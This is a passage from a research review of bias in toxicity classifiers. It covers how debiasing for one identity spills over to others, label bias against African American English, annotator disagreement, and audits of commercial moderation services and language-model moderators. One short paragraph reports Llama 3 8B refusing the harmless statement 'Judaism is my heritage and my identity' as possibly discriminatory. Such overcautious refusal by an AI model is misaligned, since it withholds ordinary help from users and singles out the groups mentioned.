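| Reweighting | Gives training examples different weights by group and label | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| MAAT | Combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Equalized odds processing | Changes some predictions at random to even out error rates | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Average of all 11 methods | | 57.5% | 29.1% |

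The large changes are better evidence of harm than the 57.5% average, because even if a method had no effect on the other attribute, chance alone would make the measured gap slightly wider in about half the scenarios. Five of the 11 methods account for about nine-tenths of the large changes.

Reject option classification can cause this harm when it corrects a model for sex. White women and non-white men often get uncertain predictions, because each belongs to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. The method gives the white women the favourable result and the non-white men the unfavourable one, which narrows the gap between the sexes but widens the gap between races. The uneven correction in the earlier four-group example works the same way.

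The three most harmful methods may also have widened gaps by making the models give the favourable label more often. They lowered accuracy by 5% to 7% but raised average recall across the two labels by 8% to 9%. In four of the five datasets, only 17% to 24% of people have the favourable label, so the models must have given it far more often. Higher rates allow larger differences between groups, just as the differences could not be as large when Gencoglu's classifiers flagged fewer comments.

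Chen and colleagues expected less harm where the two attributes overlap more, for example if most members of the disadvantaged sex also belong to the disadvantaged race. The results lean that way, with a correlation of −0.64 between overlap and harm. But each dataset has only one value for overlap, so the ten data points contain only five different values, all weak, from −0.069 to 0.101. With groups of equal size, the highest value means that 55% of one group shares the matching value of the other attribute. By the earlier formula, closing the gender gap would then guarantee only that the race gap is below 90 points. The two health datasets have almost identical overlap, yet the attribute left out became less fair in 69% of scenarios on one and 50% on the other.

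These results suggest that debiasing a toxicity classifier for some identities could either help or harm the others. The Meta Fair Classifier, which puts constraints into training as Gencoglu's method does, did great harm. Equalized odds processing, which shares that method's goal of equal error rates, usually helped the other attribute. A toxicity classifier can also more easily avoid spillover, because many Jigsaw comments about women mention neither Black nor white people. Everyone in these records has both a sex and a race or age, so any correction for one attribute affects people in some group of the other.

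### Stereotypes in language models

A site that moderates with a general-purpose language model might try to remove one bias from it without retraining it. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four ways of doing so on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two of them, logit steering and activation patching, subtract a "bias direction" from the numbers inside the model as it processes text. BiasEdit changes a small part of the model's weights, and the fourth technique adds an instruction to the prompt. Each run targeted one kind of bias (gender, race, religion or profession), and the researchers then measured bias in all four categories.

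They used StereoSet, a collection of sentences with three possible continuations: one fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is unrelated. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotype more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of the two meaningful continuations to the unrelated one. A combined score, ICAT, rewards both:

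$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\ 100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

Chand and colleagues conclude that removing one bias often makes others worse. ICAT improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of the 160 runs. It got significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 measurements of untargeted biases, three per run.

However, ICAT can fall even when bias decreases. If LMS drops from 90 to 80 while the stereotype score improves from 60 to 58, ICAT falls from 72 to 67. Some of the reported damage may therefore be a loss of coherence. Average scores on the targeted biases also suggest this. Runs that targeted profession lowered ICAT for profession by 3.2 points, and runs that targeted race lowered it by 1.7 points for race and 3.2 for profession.

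Three of the four techniques also failed to reduce the bias they targeted in most runs. Logit steering lowered the targeted stereotype score in 35% of runs, activation patching in 42.5% and the prompt in 45%. BiasEdit lowered it in 72.5%, but its effects varied most between models. When a technique doesn't reduce the bias it targets, any damage elsewhere isn't a trade-off for greater fairness.

Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest setbacks when debiasing targeted another category. Chand and colleagues suggest that models link religion closely with race and gender, but note that the small number of examples could exaggerate the swings. StereoSet has only 78 usable examples for religion, compared with 976 for race, so a single changed answer moves the religion stereotype score by 1.3 points.

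For toxicity classification, these results are mainly a reason to test a fairness prompt on every identity. Wang and colleagues scored each of their fairness prompts only on the identity it named. The stereotype scores can't predict the results of testing on every identity, because a model can prefer a stereotyped sentence and still flag harmless comments about every group at the same rate.

### Harm hidden by an average

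In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) also tested for spillover. They trained three language models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to answer questions about gender without relying on stereotypes, then tested them on other identities. Most of the averages improved, but results for some identities got worse.

The questions come from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. In one, parents can choose between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model is asked which is bad at the job. The ambiguous version gives no evidence, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other version adds details about the teachers' experience and reviews that settle the question.

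The training method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to produce the preferred answer relative to the other. Paraschou and colleagues made 7,694 such pairs from 3,847 questions about gender. After training, average accuracy rose by 14.5 points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. Accuracy improved for every identity in every model when both kinds of question were counted together.

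The results for Llama on physical appearance show what that total conceals:

| Questions about physical appearance | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 57.6% | 43.3% | −14.3 |
| With enough evidence | 68.0% | 88.2% | +20.3 |
| All | 62.8% | 65.7% | +3.0 |

Accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance also fell by 11.0 points for Mistral and 2.4 for Qwen. Llama's accuracy fell by 5.6 points on sexual orientation and 4.0 on disability, but rose by 11.6 on race.

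Averaging over identities also hides the problem. The published averages for ambiguous questions count gender, the identity the models were trained on, twice, once for the training questions and once for new ones. Without gender, the average gain shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.3 for Llama, from 2.8 to 1.1 for Mistral, and from 2.9 to about 2.1 for Qwen. The 2.1 for Qwen reflects corrections to two starting scores that don't match the paper's other tables.

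Training may have made the models more likely to choose a person instead of answering that nobody can tell. That would raise accuracy when the text contains enough evidence and lower it when it doesn't, as happened with physical appearance. It can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on race rose for both kinds of question. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the wrong answers followed stereotypes, since a model that guessed evenly between two people would lose accuracy without favouring either.

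A toxicity classifier can likewise become more or less likely to flag comments, and overall accuracy can then hide a rise in false positives or misses for one group. The losses would probably differ in size from those on BBQ, which tests the conclusions models draw about people, not their ability to recognise abuse. Paraschou and colleagues didn't train a model on several identities at once, so their results show a risk of single-identity training but not whether joint training avoids it.

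### What joint debiasing costs and gains

Chen and colleagues measured how much more performance drops when a model is debiased for a second attribute. Debiasing for one attribute lowered accuracy by 2.1% on average, and debiasing for both lowered it by 2.4%. The loss in F1, averaged over the two labels, rose from 0.8% to 1.7%. They warn that studies reporting only accuracy would miss this.

Most of the extra loss comes from Prejudice Remover, which adds a penalty for dependence on the protected attributes. Its F1 loss was 3.4% with one attribute and 10.4% with two. Across the other methods, the average loss rises only from 0.6% to 0.9%. Reweighting had no loss with two attributes and narrowed the largest gap between combined groups in 90% of scenarios. But Chen and colleagues compared joint debiasing only with no debiasing on that measure, so the figure doesn't show whether joint debiasing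 beats debiasing for one attribute.

Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) make the missing comparison in a medical study, *FairEnc*. They trained a model to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, using 10,000 retinal images with clinical notes. They used a language model to rewrite the notes, removing each patient's race, gender, ethnicity, language and age or replacing them with random values. The glaucoma model learned to treat the rewritten versions of a note as equivalent. Two penalties also discouraged it from encoding the chosen attributes in its representation of the image.

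They trained versions for each attribute and for every combination of attributes. The table gives the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever gap is larger, in points. It covers only the attributes that each version debiased.

| Debiased for | AUC | Race | Gender | Ethnicity | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute at a time | 69.5–73.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 21.2 |
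| Gender and ethnicity | 73.6 | – | 2.7 | 10.1 | – |
| Race and language | 61.9 | 13.6 | – | – | 24.7 |
| Race and gender | 68.6 | 14.6 | 9.8 | – | – |
| All four | 74.0 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 11.0 | 11.6 |

Debiasing for gender and ethnicity together left smaller gaps in both than debiasing for each alone, but debiasing for race and language together widened both gaps and made the model worse at detecting the disease. The model debiased for all four attributes still had smaller gaps on every attribute than the single-attribute models.

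Elhabebe and colleagues point to base rates as an explanation. In their data, glaucoma is about equally common across gender and ethnicity groups but not across race and language groups. When a disease is more common in one group, the image features that reveal it also carry some information about the group, so a penalty that removes information about the group can also remove information about the disease. But pairing race with gender also gave poor results, although the gender groups are balanced, and adding more attributes somehow removed the conflict between race and language.

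Chance could also plausibly explain the result, since each figure is an average of three runs and the language gap of 24.7 has a standard deviation of 21.4. The comparison also favours the version for all four attributes, because the researchers used its settings for every other combination. The penalties add up over attributes, so a version for one attribute trains under a much weaker total penalty.

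If differences in base rates cause the conflict, religion would be most likely to produce it in the Jigsaw data, because its groups differ most in base rate. This concern applies mainly to methods that hide groups from a classifier, such as the one Schäfer and colleagues tested. Constraints that equalize error rates, like Gencoglu's, needn't create the same conflict because they don't require a classifier to hide which group a comment mentions.

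Elhabebe and colleagues also tested the full version on 1,158 retinal photographs from Egypt and compared age groups, although the image penalties hadn't covered age. The error gap between age groups was 6.5 points, compared with 9.7 for the original model. The rewritten notes had already removed or randomised age, so this improvement may not be spillover from the penalties for other identities. It also involved some levelling down, as AUC for the worst-served age group fell from 71.0 to 66.6.

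### Removing one identity after another

A site that has already debiased a model for gender may want to add race instead of starting again. Cheng and colleagues tested both approaches on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. They trained the embeddings on about 56 million sentences from Reddit using word2vec, a method that learns each word's list from the words that appear near it.

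Their method first finds a bias direction. For gender, it compares the lists for words such as "he" and "she" and identifies the main ways in which they differ. It then removes that part from words that should be neutral, such as "doctor":

$$w' = w - \sum_i (w \cdot b_i)\, b_i$$

Here *w* is the list of numbers for a word and the $b_i$ are the bias directions, two for each identity. The method then rescales the result to length 1.

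They measured the remaining bias as the average distance between words for groups, such as "Muslim", and words that reflect stereotypes, such as "terrorist". A higher score means a weaker association. In the table, the column for removal in sequence gives the score for the identity removed last.

| Score for | Other identity removed | Original | Removed alone | Removed in sequence | Removed together |
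|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Gender | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| Race | Religion | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.889 | 0.940 |
| Gender | Race | 0.623 | 0.695 | 0.654 | 0.695 |
| Gender | Religion | 0.623 | 0.695 | 0.654 | 0.790 |
| Religion | Gender | 0.859 | 0.937 | 0.865 | 0.941 |
| Religion | Race | 0.859 | 0.937 | 0.865 | 0.940 |

Removing race bias after gender bias left the race score at 0.892, where it had started. Removing both together gave 0.924, almost the same as removing race bias alone. After the gender step alone, the race score was 0.894, almost unchanged. So removing gender bias first made the later correction for race ineffective, but didn't itself increase race bias.

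Word analogies show a similar effect. After the researchers removed religion and then gender, the embeddings still completed one analogy as "man is to chairman as woman is to secretary". When they removed both together, the top five analogies gave men and women the same occupations.

In one case, removing gender, race and religion together gave a worse race score (0.880) than removing them one after another (0.891) or not debiasing (0.892). Cheng and colleagues mark this result as statistically insignificant.

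They explain the failures of sequential removal by geometry: the bias directions for different identities aren't at right angles, so one removal can partly cancel another. Suppose the gender and race directions are 60 degrees apart, and a word has a gender component of 2 and a race component of 1.87:

| Step | Gender component | Race component |
|---|---|---|
| Original word | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| Remove gender | 0 | 0.87 |
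| Then remove race | −0.43 | 0 |
| Remove the whole plane containing both | 0 | 0 |

Removing the gender direction also removes part of the race component, because the two directions overlap. Removing the race direction next brings back some of the gender component, with the opposite sign. Removing the plane that contains both directions avoids this.

This is a good argument for joint removal, but it doesn't explain the experiment's results. In the example, the gender component returns and race, which is removed last, ends at zero, whereas Cheng and colleagues found the failure in the identity removed last. The angles between the directions also seem to have made little difference. Cheng and colleagues report that the gender direction is closer to the race direction than to the religion direction, yet the gender score was 0.654 whether race or religion was removed first. Something about running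 the procedure twice probably caused the poor scores, whatever the first identity was.

Overlap between the identity directions may better explain why joint removal fails. The published method lists the directions for all identities and subtracts the component along each one separately. If two directions overlap, this subtracts the shared part twice. In the example, it would leave a gender component of −0.93 and a race component of −1.00 instead of zero for both. Replacing the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same space would prevent this, but Cheng and colleagues don't mention that step.

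Order mattered less in a related study. In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) removed information about one attribute, such as gender, from text representations in several languages. They got similar results whether they first removed a direction shared by all the languages or a separate direction for each language. They also argue that a single joint removal can leave traces of the attribute, because the shared direction may not match the direction in any one language. Their method combines languages rather than identities, so it doesn't directly test removing gender and then race.

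These findings are most relevant to classifiers like Gencoglu's, which leave the language model unchanged and train a small network on its output. A site could remove bias directions from that output before training the network. But weaker links between words don't guarantee equal error rates, so the site would still need to compare the classifier's decisions across identities. The experiment also provides little evidence about joint constraints, which act on all identities in every training step rather than one after another.

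### Why biases move together or apart

Overlap between groups is the simplest explanation for spillover. In the earlier examples with gender and race, overlap could narrow or widen the other gap. It is unlikely to explain large effects when it is as weak as in the data Chen and colleagues used.

Shared features can cause spillover even when no comment mentions both identities. If a classifier relies on a feature that responds to any mention of a minority, training it to reduce religious bias may weaken that feature and also reduce false positives on comments about race. But if a feature distinguishes insults from neutral descriptions of several groups, weakening it could increase errors for all of them. Chand and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, but they didn't test whether biases with more similar directions affected each other more.

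Cheng and colleagues explained their Jigsaw results with generalized prejudice, an idea the psychologist Gordon Allport described in 1954. If people who look down on one group also look down on others, the same people may write abuse about women, Muslims and Black people, and a classifier may learn to associate all three with toxicity.

Generalized prejudice could explain why several biases appear in the same classifier, but not why reducing one reduces another. A classifier might learn the link between "women" and abuse separately from the link between "Muslims" and abuse, even if the same people caused both. Correcting one would leave the other intact. Generalized prejudice can make biases fall together only if the classifier stores them in a shared feature. It also predicts only positive correlations, while several of these experiments found that correcting one bias made another worse.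 Cheng and colleagues suggest another human cause, that developers who ignore one bias may tend to ignore others. This would affect whether anyone attempts a correction, not what the correction does.

A model can change how often it gives a certain answer without any overlap or prejudice. Such a change fits Gencoglu's reduction in flags, Chen and colleagues' extra favourable predictions, and some of the results on ambiguous questions.

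A site could test these explanations on its own classifier by debiasing for gender, then adjusting the threshold so that the new version flags as many comments as the old one. If the change in race bias disappeared, a change in the number of flags had probably caused it. If it remained, the site could look only at comments that mention race but not gender. A change in race bias on those comments couldn't come from overlap and would suggest that shared features caused it.

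## What audits of datasets and of systems in use show

The error rates in the toxicity experiments all depend on labels that people assigned, so biased labels can make the fairer of two classifiers look worse.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments about Muslims and 100 of 1,000 comments about Christians are really toxic. Annotators label all the toxic comments correctly, but they also mark 90 harmless comments about Muslims as toxic. One classifier flags every comment the annotators called toxic and 5% of the rest. Another flags every comment that is really toxic and 5% of the harmless ones.

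| Classifier | Measured FPR (Muslims, Christians) | Measured FNR (Muslims, Christians) | Real FPR (Muslims, Christians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the annotators | 5%, 5% | 0%, 0% | 14.5%, 5% |
| Ignores their mistake | 5%, 5% | 45%, 0% | 5%, 5% |

The fairer classifier has a measured bias of 45 points, compared with zero for the one that copies the annotators, because it doesn't flag most of the harmless comments that the annotators called toxic, and these count as errors. Constraints on error rates, for one identity or several, would therefore favour the less fair classifier.

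### Labels on African American English

The best-documented labelling bias concerns the writer's dialect rather than the groups a text mentions. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all the classifiers flagged tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. This doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, since the tweets in the two dialects may have differed in content.

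*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that annotators in a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its likely dialect. The text stayed the same, so the difference came from the annotators. In a 2022 study by Sap's group, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Labels from such annotators would teach a classifier to over-flag what Black people write and to miss abuse aimed at them.

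Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, looked at race and gender together in about 92,000 labelled tweets. They reported two main results, which concern different labels:

- Tweets with features of African American English were up to 3.7 times as likely to have the label "abusive". Gender made little difference.
- Tweets with features typical of African American men were up to 77% more likely to have the label "hateful". For African American women, the rate was only slightly higher than for white women.

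Kim and colleagues calculated both figures from logistic regressions, which usually give odds ratios. If the 3.7 is an odds ratio, the ratio of probabilities is smaller. For example, if 25% of other tweets were labelled abusive, 55% of tweets in African American English would be, which is 2.2 times the rate.

The result for men is weak evidence of bias against a combined group. The dataset doesn't record who wrote each tweet, so Kim and colleagues used classifiers to guess race and gender from the language. They describe the combined effect as small and say measurement error could affect it. They also had no independent check on whether the labels were correct.

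### Correcting the labels instead of the classifier

If the labels cause the bias, correcting them may work better than debiasing a classifier trained on them. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa on the same collection of tweets.

Researchers took tweets in African American English that were labelled toxic and used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite them in white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the rewritten version as harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them on average.

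The next table compares relabelling with two debiasing methods. One trains the classifier alongside a second model that uses only dialect, so that the classifier relies less on dialect. The other trains only on the one-third of tweets that were hardest for a classifier. The last three columns come from a separate set of tweets whose authors stated their race.

| Training | FPR, African American English | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Gap in points |
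|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 |
| Dialect-only second model | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Relabelling beat the best debiasing method on false positives by only one point, but it reduced the gap between authors by about a third. Neither of the other two methods in the table changed that gap much.

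Zhou and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and warn against using it on real sites. The rewriting sometimes changed more than dialect. In one example, GPT-3 replaced a swear word with "like", so the new label may reflect the missing swear word rather than the change in dialect. The procedure also changes labels only from toxic to harmless, and the published results don't show whether the classifier then missed more abuse in African American English.

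None of the methods Zhou and colleagues compared limits error rates, so their study doesn't show that relabelling beats constraints like Gencoglu's. A site could use both, correcting the labels first and then training under constraints. But it would have to correct them for every identity in the joint objective, whereas Zhou and colleagues corrected for one dialect.

### Whose judgement counts as correct

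Correcting labels requires deciding who gets to say what is toxic. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts that concern eight groups. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and the direction depended on the group:

- For posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members did.
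- For posts about Asian people, outsiders gave lower ratings and more often missed harm that members saw.
- For posts about Latino people, Mexicans and Muslims, disagreements in the two directions were more balanced.

A single adjustment to all labels would therefore help some groups and harm others. But the 27.5% overstates the effect of membership, because raters often disagreed whichever panel they were on. A rough calculation from the levels of agreement in these data suggests that two three-person panels from the same population would disagree on almost a quarter of posts. The consistent differences in direction are better evidence that membership affects ratings.

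The choice of labels had a modest effect on the classifiers. Suvarna and colleagues trained the same language model on labels from members, from outsiders or from both, then tested it against members' labels. Accuracy was 75.2% with members' labels, 72.3% with outsiders' labels and 74.9% with both. The difference between using members' labels and using both is two of the 669 test posts.

Members of the same group don't all agree on what is toxic. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that a single label from inside a community hides its members' differing views. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested which annotator characteristics could explain polarised toxicity labels, and found links to ethnicity and gender most consistently. Both are identities that joint debiasing tries to treat equally, so who labels the data can affect the measured gaps between groups.

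### Two versions of Perspective

Perspective is one of the few systems in use where the effect of a known correction can be seen. Jigsaw added training data to improve the sixth version's performance on short comments, but the gains didn't extend to every group. Borkan and colleagues found no improvement for comments about Black or Asian people, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples that mentioned these groups.

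Their template sentences show the same unevenness. The next table shows how often a harmless sentence containing the word scored as more toxic than one without it. The ideal is 50%.

| Word | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| transgender | 91% | 82% |
| gay | 98% | 97% |
| black | 76% | 82% |
| African American | 45% | 66% |

For "black" and "African American", these shifts were too small to make many harmless sentences score higher than toxic ones. But they provide no evidence that correcting some identities helped the others. Other changes between the versions could have contributed to the shifts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the added data.

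These results are now historical because of Perspective's closure. Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement, so sites that still rely on the service need to know how the alternatives treat different groups.

### Five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) report the broadest audit of such services. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table gives overall error rates on Civil Comments and on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hateful statements that mostly avoid slurs. Half of the texts in each set are toxic.

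| Service | FPR, Civil Comments | FNR, Civil Comments | FPR, ToxiGen | FNR, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | about 54% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

(The printed FNR for OpenAI on ToxiGen is 33.2%, but the reported accuracy of 70.3% implies about 54%.)

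Perspective wrongly flagged almost nothing on ToxiGen because it flagged very little at all, so it would rank first there in an audit that counted only false positives. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a moderation company, found a similar problem across languages. When only false positives are counted, the language that a system handles worst can appear to be the most fairly treated.

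The services tended to over-flag harmless text about Black, LGBTQ+, Jewish and Muslim people. They more often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people, and missed much of the indirect hate against LGBTQ+ people. So the same group can face both errors, depending on how people write about it. Most services under-protected disabled people, but Google's flagged up to 99% of harmless ToxiGen texts about some groups, most often those about disabled and Jewish people.

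Hartmann and colleagues swapped words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones to check whether the words themselves caused the errors. Every service gave higher scores to sentences with words for LGBTQ+ people. The effect was small for women and Black people, and words for Latino people often lowered the score. The word "Black" therefore probably explains only part of the over-flagging of comments about Black people. Dialect and reclaimed slurs may account for some of the rest.

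The audit also encountered unreliable labels. Two of the researchers read a sample of about 2,000 errors and judged that some of the supposed false positives were hateful and some of the supposed misses were not. Such cases made up 2% to 13% of the codes they assigned to false positives and 7% to 12% of those they assigned to misses, depending on the service.

*ModelCitizens* gives a newer comparison that scores systems against group members' own labels. Perspective was right on 69% of posts about women and 51% of posts about Black people. OpenAI's service scored 74% and 54%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 77% and 63%. The test set has only about 70 posts about Black people, so the figures for that group are uncertain by several points, but all three systems did better on posts about women.

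### Language models as moderators

Some newer language models give women the least protection of any group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models in September 2026 on 421 sentence templates, each filled in for seven groups. Only the group's name changed, so the gaps couldn't be due to some comments being harder to classify than others.

One audit compared each group's error rate with the average for the other six groups on the same templates. The model Hy4 Preview missed 32 of 325 hateful statements about women, or 9.8%, compared with about 1.5% for the other groups, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points. Both models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, so a site that checked only overall performance would not have noticed these differences.

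The models' written explanations suggest a reason. When Hy4 missed a statement about women, it often described the statement as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual. When the same statement was about another group, it usually recognised an attack on a protected group. Adding a definition of hate speech that names sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap, and one model then missed more hate against immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention.

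This gap is between women and groups from other identity categories, such as Muslims and Black people. Cheng and colleagues' joint constraints would not detect it because they compare women only with men, but an overall comparison could.

Most of the differences in false positives between groups disappeared when Wang and Song used identical templates for each group. The differences that remained in the full test came from reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups.

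Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, examined reclaimed slurs in more detail, using 300 posts that contain one of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people or women. They tested four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective. None reliably agreed with community members, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

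Some models also refuse harmless prompts that mention a group. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity", saying that a reply could be discriminatory. The same audit describes protection against harmful prompts as highly uneven, but DeepSeek-R1-7B's highest rate of harmful compliance for any group was 0.59%, so that model's differences between groups were small in absolute terms.

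### What an audit can't see

These audits find real gaps in systems in use, but they can't show which training method caused them. An outside auditor sees only the input text and the output score, and a gap could come from the labels, the choice of training comments, the threshold or the training objective.

None of the audits identifies a classifier in use that was trained with joint constraints. Most of the vendors in the 2025 audit publish too little about their models and training methods for readers to tell whether they used such constraints. Perspective's known correction changed the training data rather than setting limits on error rates.

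Audits also age quickly. Vendors can change a model without notice, and the 2025 audit describes the services as they were in 2024.

### Missing group labels

A site that wanted to audit its own classifier, or train one jointly, would need to know which groups its comments concern. Only a quarter of Jigsaw's 1.8 million comments have identity labels, and some groups have few labeled examples. About 2,500 comments mention transgender people, and about 530 of those are toxic. A 15% test set would contain about 80 of the toxic ones, so if the classifier missed a quarter of them, the false negative rate would have a standard error of about 5 points. Combined groups are even smaller, and none of the audits of systems in use reports error rates for them, so those audits can't detect whether a classifier that treats women and Black people fairly on average treats Black women unfairly.

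Word lists are a cheaper source of group labels but miss comments that refer to a group indirectly. In the 2025 audit, paraphrased references to the target accounted for 8% to 15% of the codes for missed hate. A site that relied on word lists would leave many of these comments out of its error rates, even though its classifier is likely to miss them.

The author's identity is usually harder to obtain. Guessing it from the text hides part of any real gap. If two groups are the same size and the guesses are right with probability *a*, and mistakes are unrelated to the labels, then:

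$$\text{measured gap} = (2a-1) \times \text{real gap}$$

The gender classifiers that Kim and colleagues used were correct about 70% of the time. At that accuracy, a real 10-point gap would appear as a 4-point gap.

Asking authors their race avoids this error. Zhou and colleagues compared tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey, but only 374 of them were African American. Nobody had labelled those tweets for toxicity, so Zhou and colleagues could compare how often the classifier flagged each group's tweets but not how often it was wrong.

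Joint debiasing on the Jigsaw labels can't correct bias against authors, because the labels mark only the identities a comment mentions. When a comment in African American English is wrongly flagged, a constraint on race counts the error only if the comment also mentions Black or white people. Reclaimed slurs present a similar difficulty, because the annotators in Chance and Chang's data judged each post assuming its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and a site that sees only the text usually can't confirm that.
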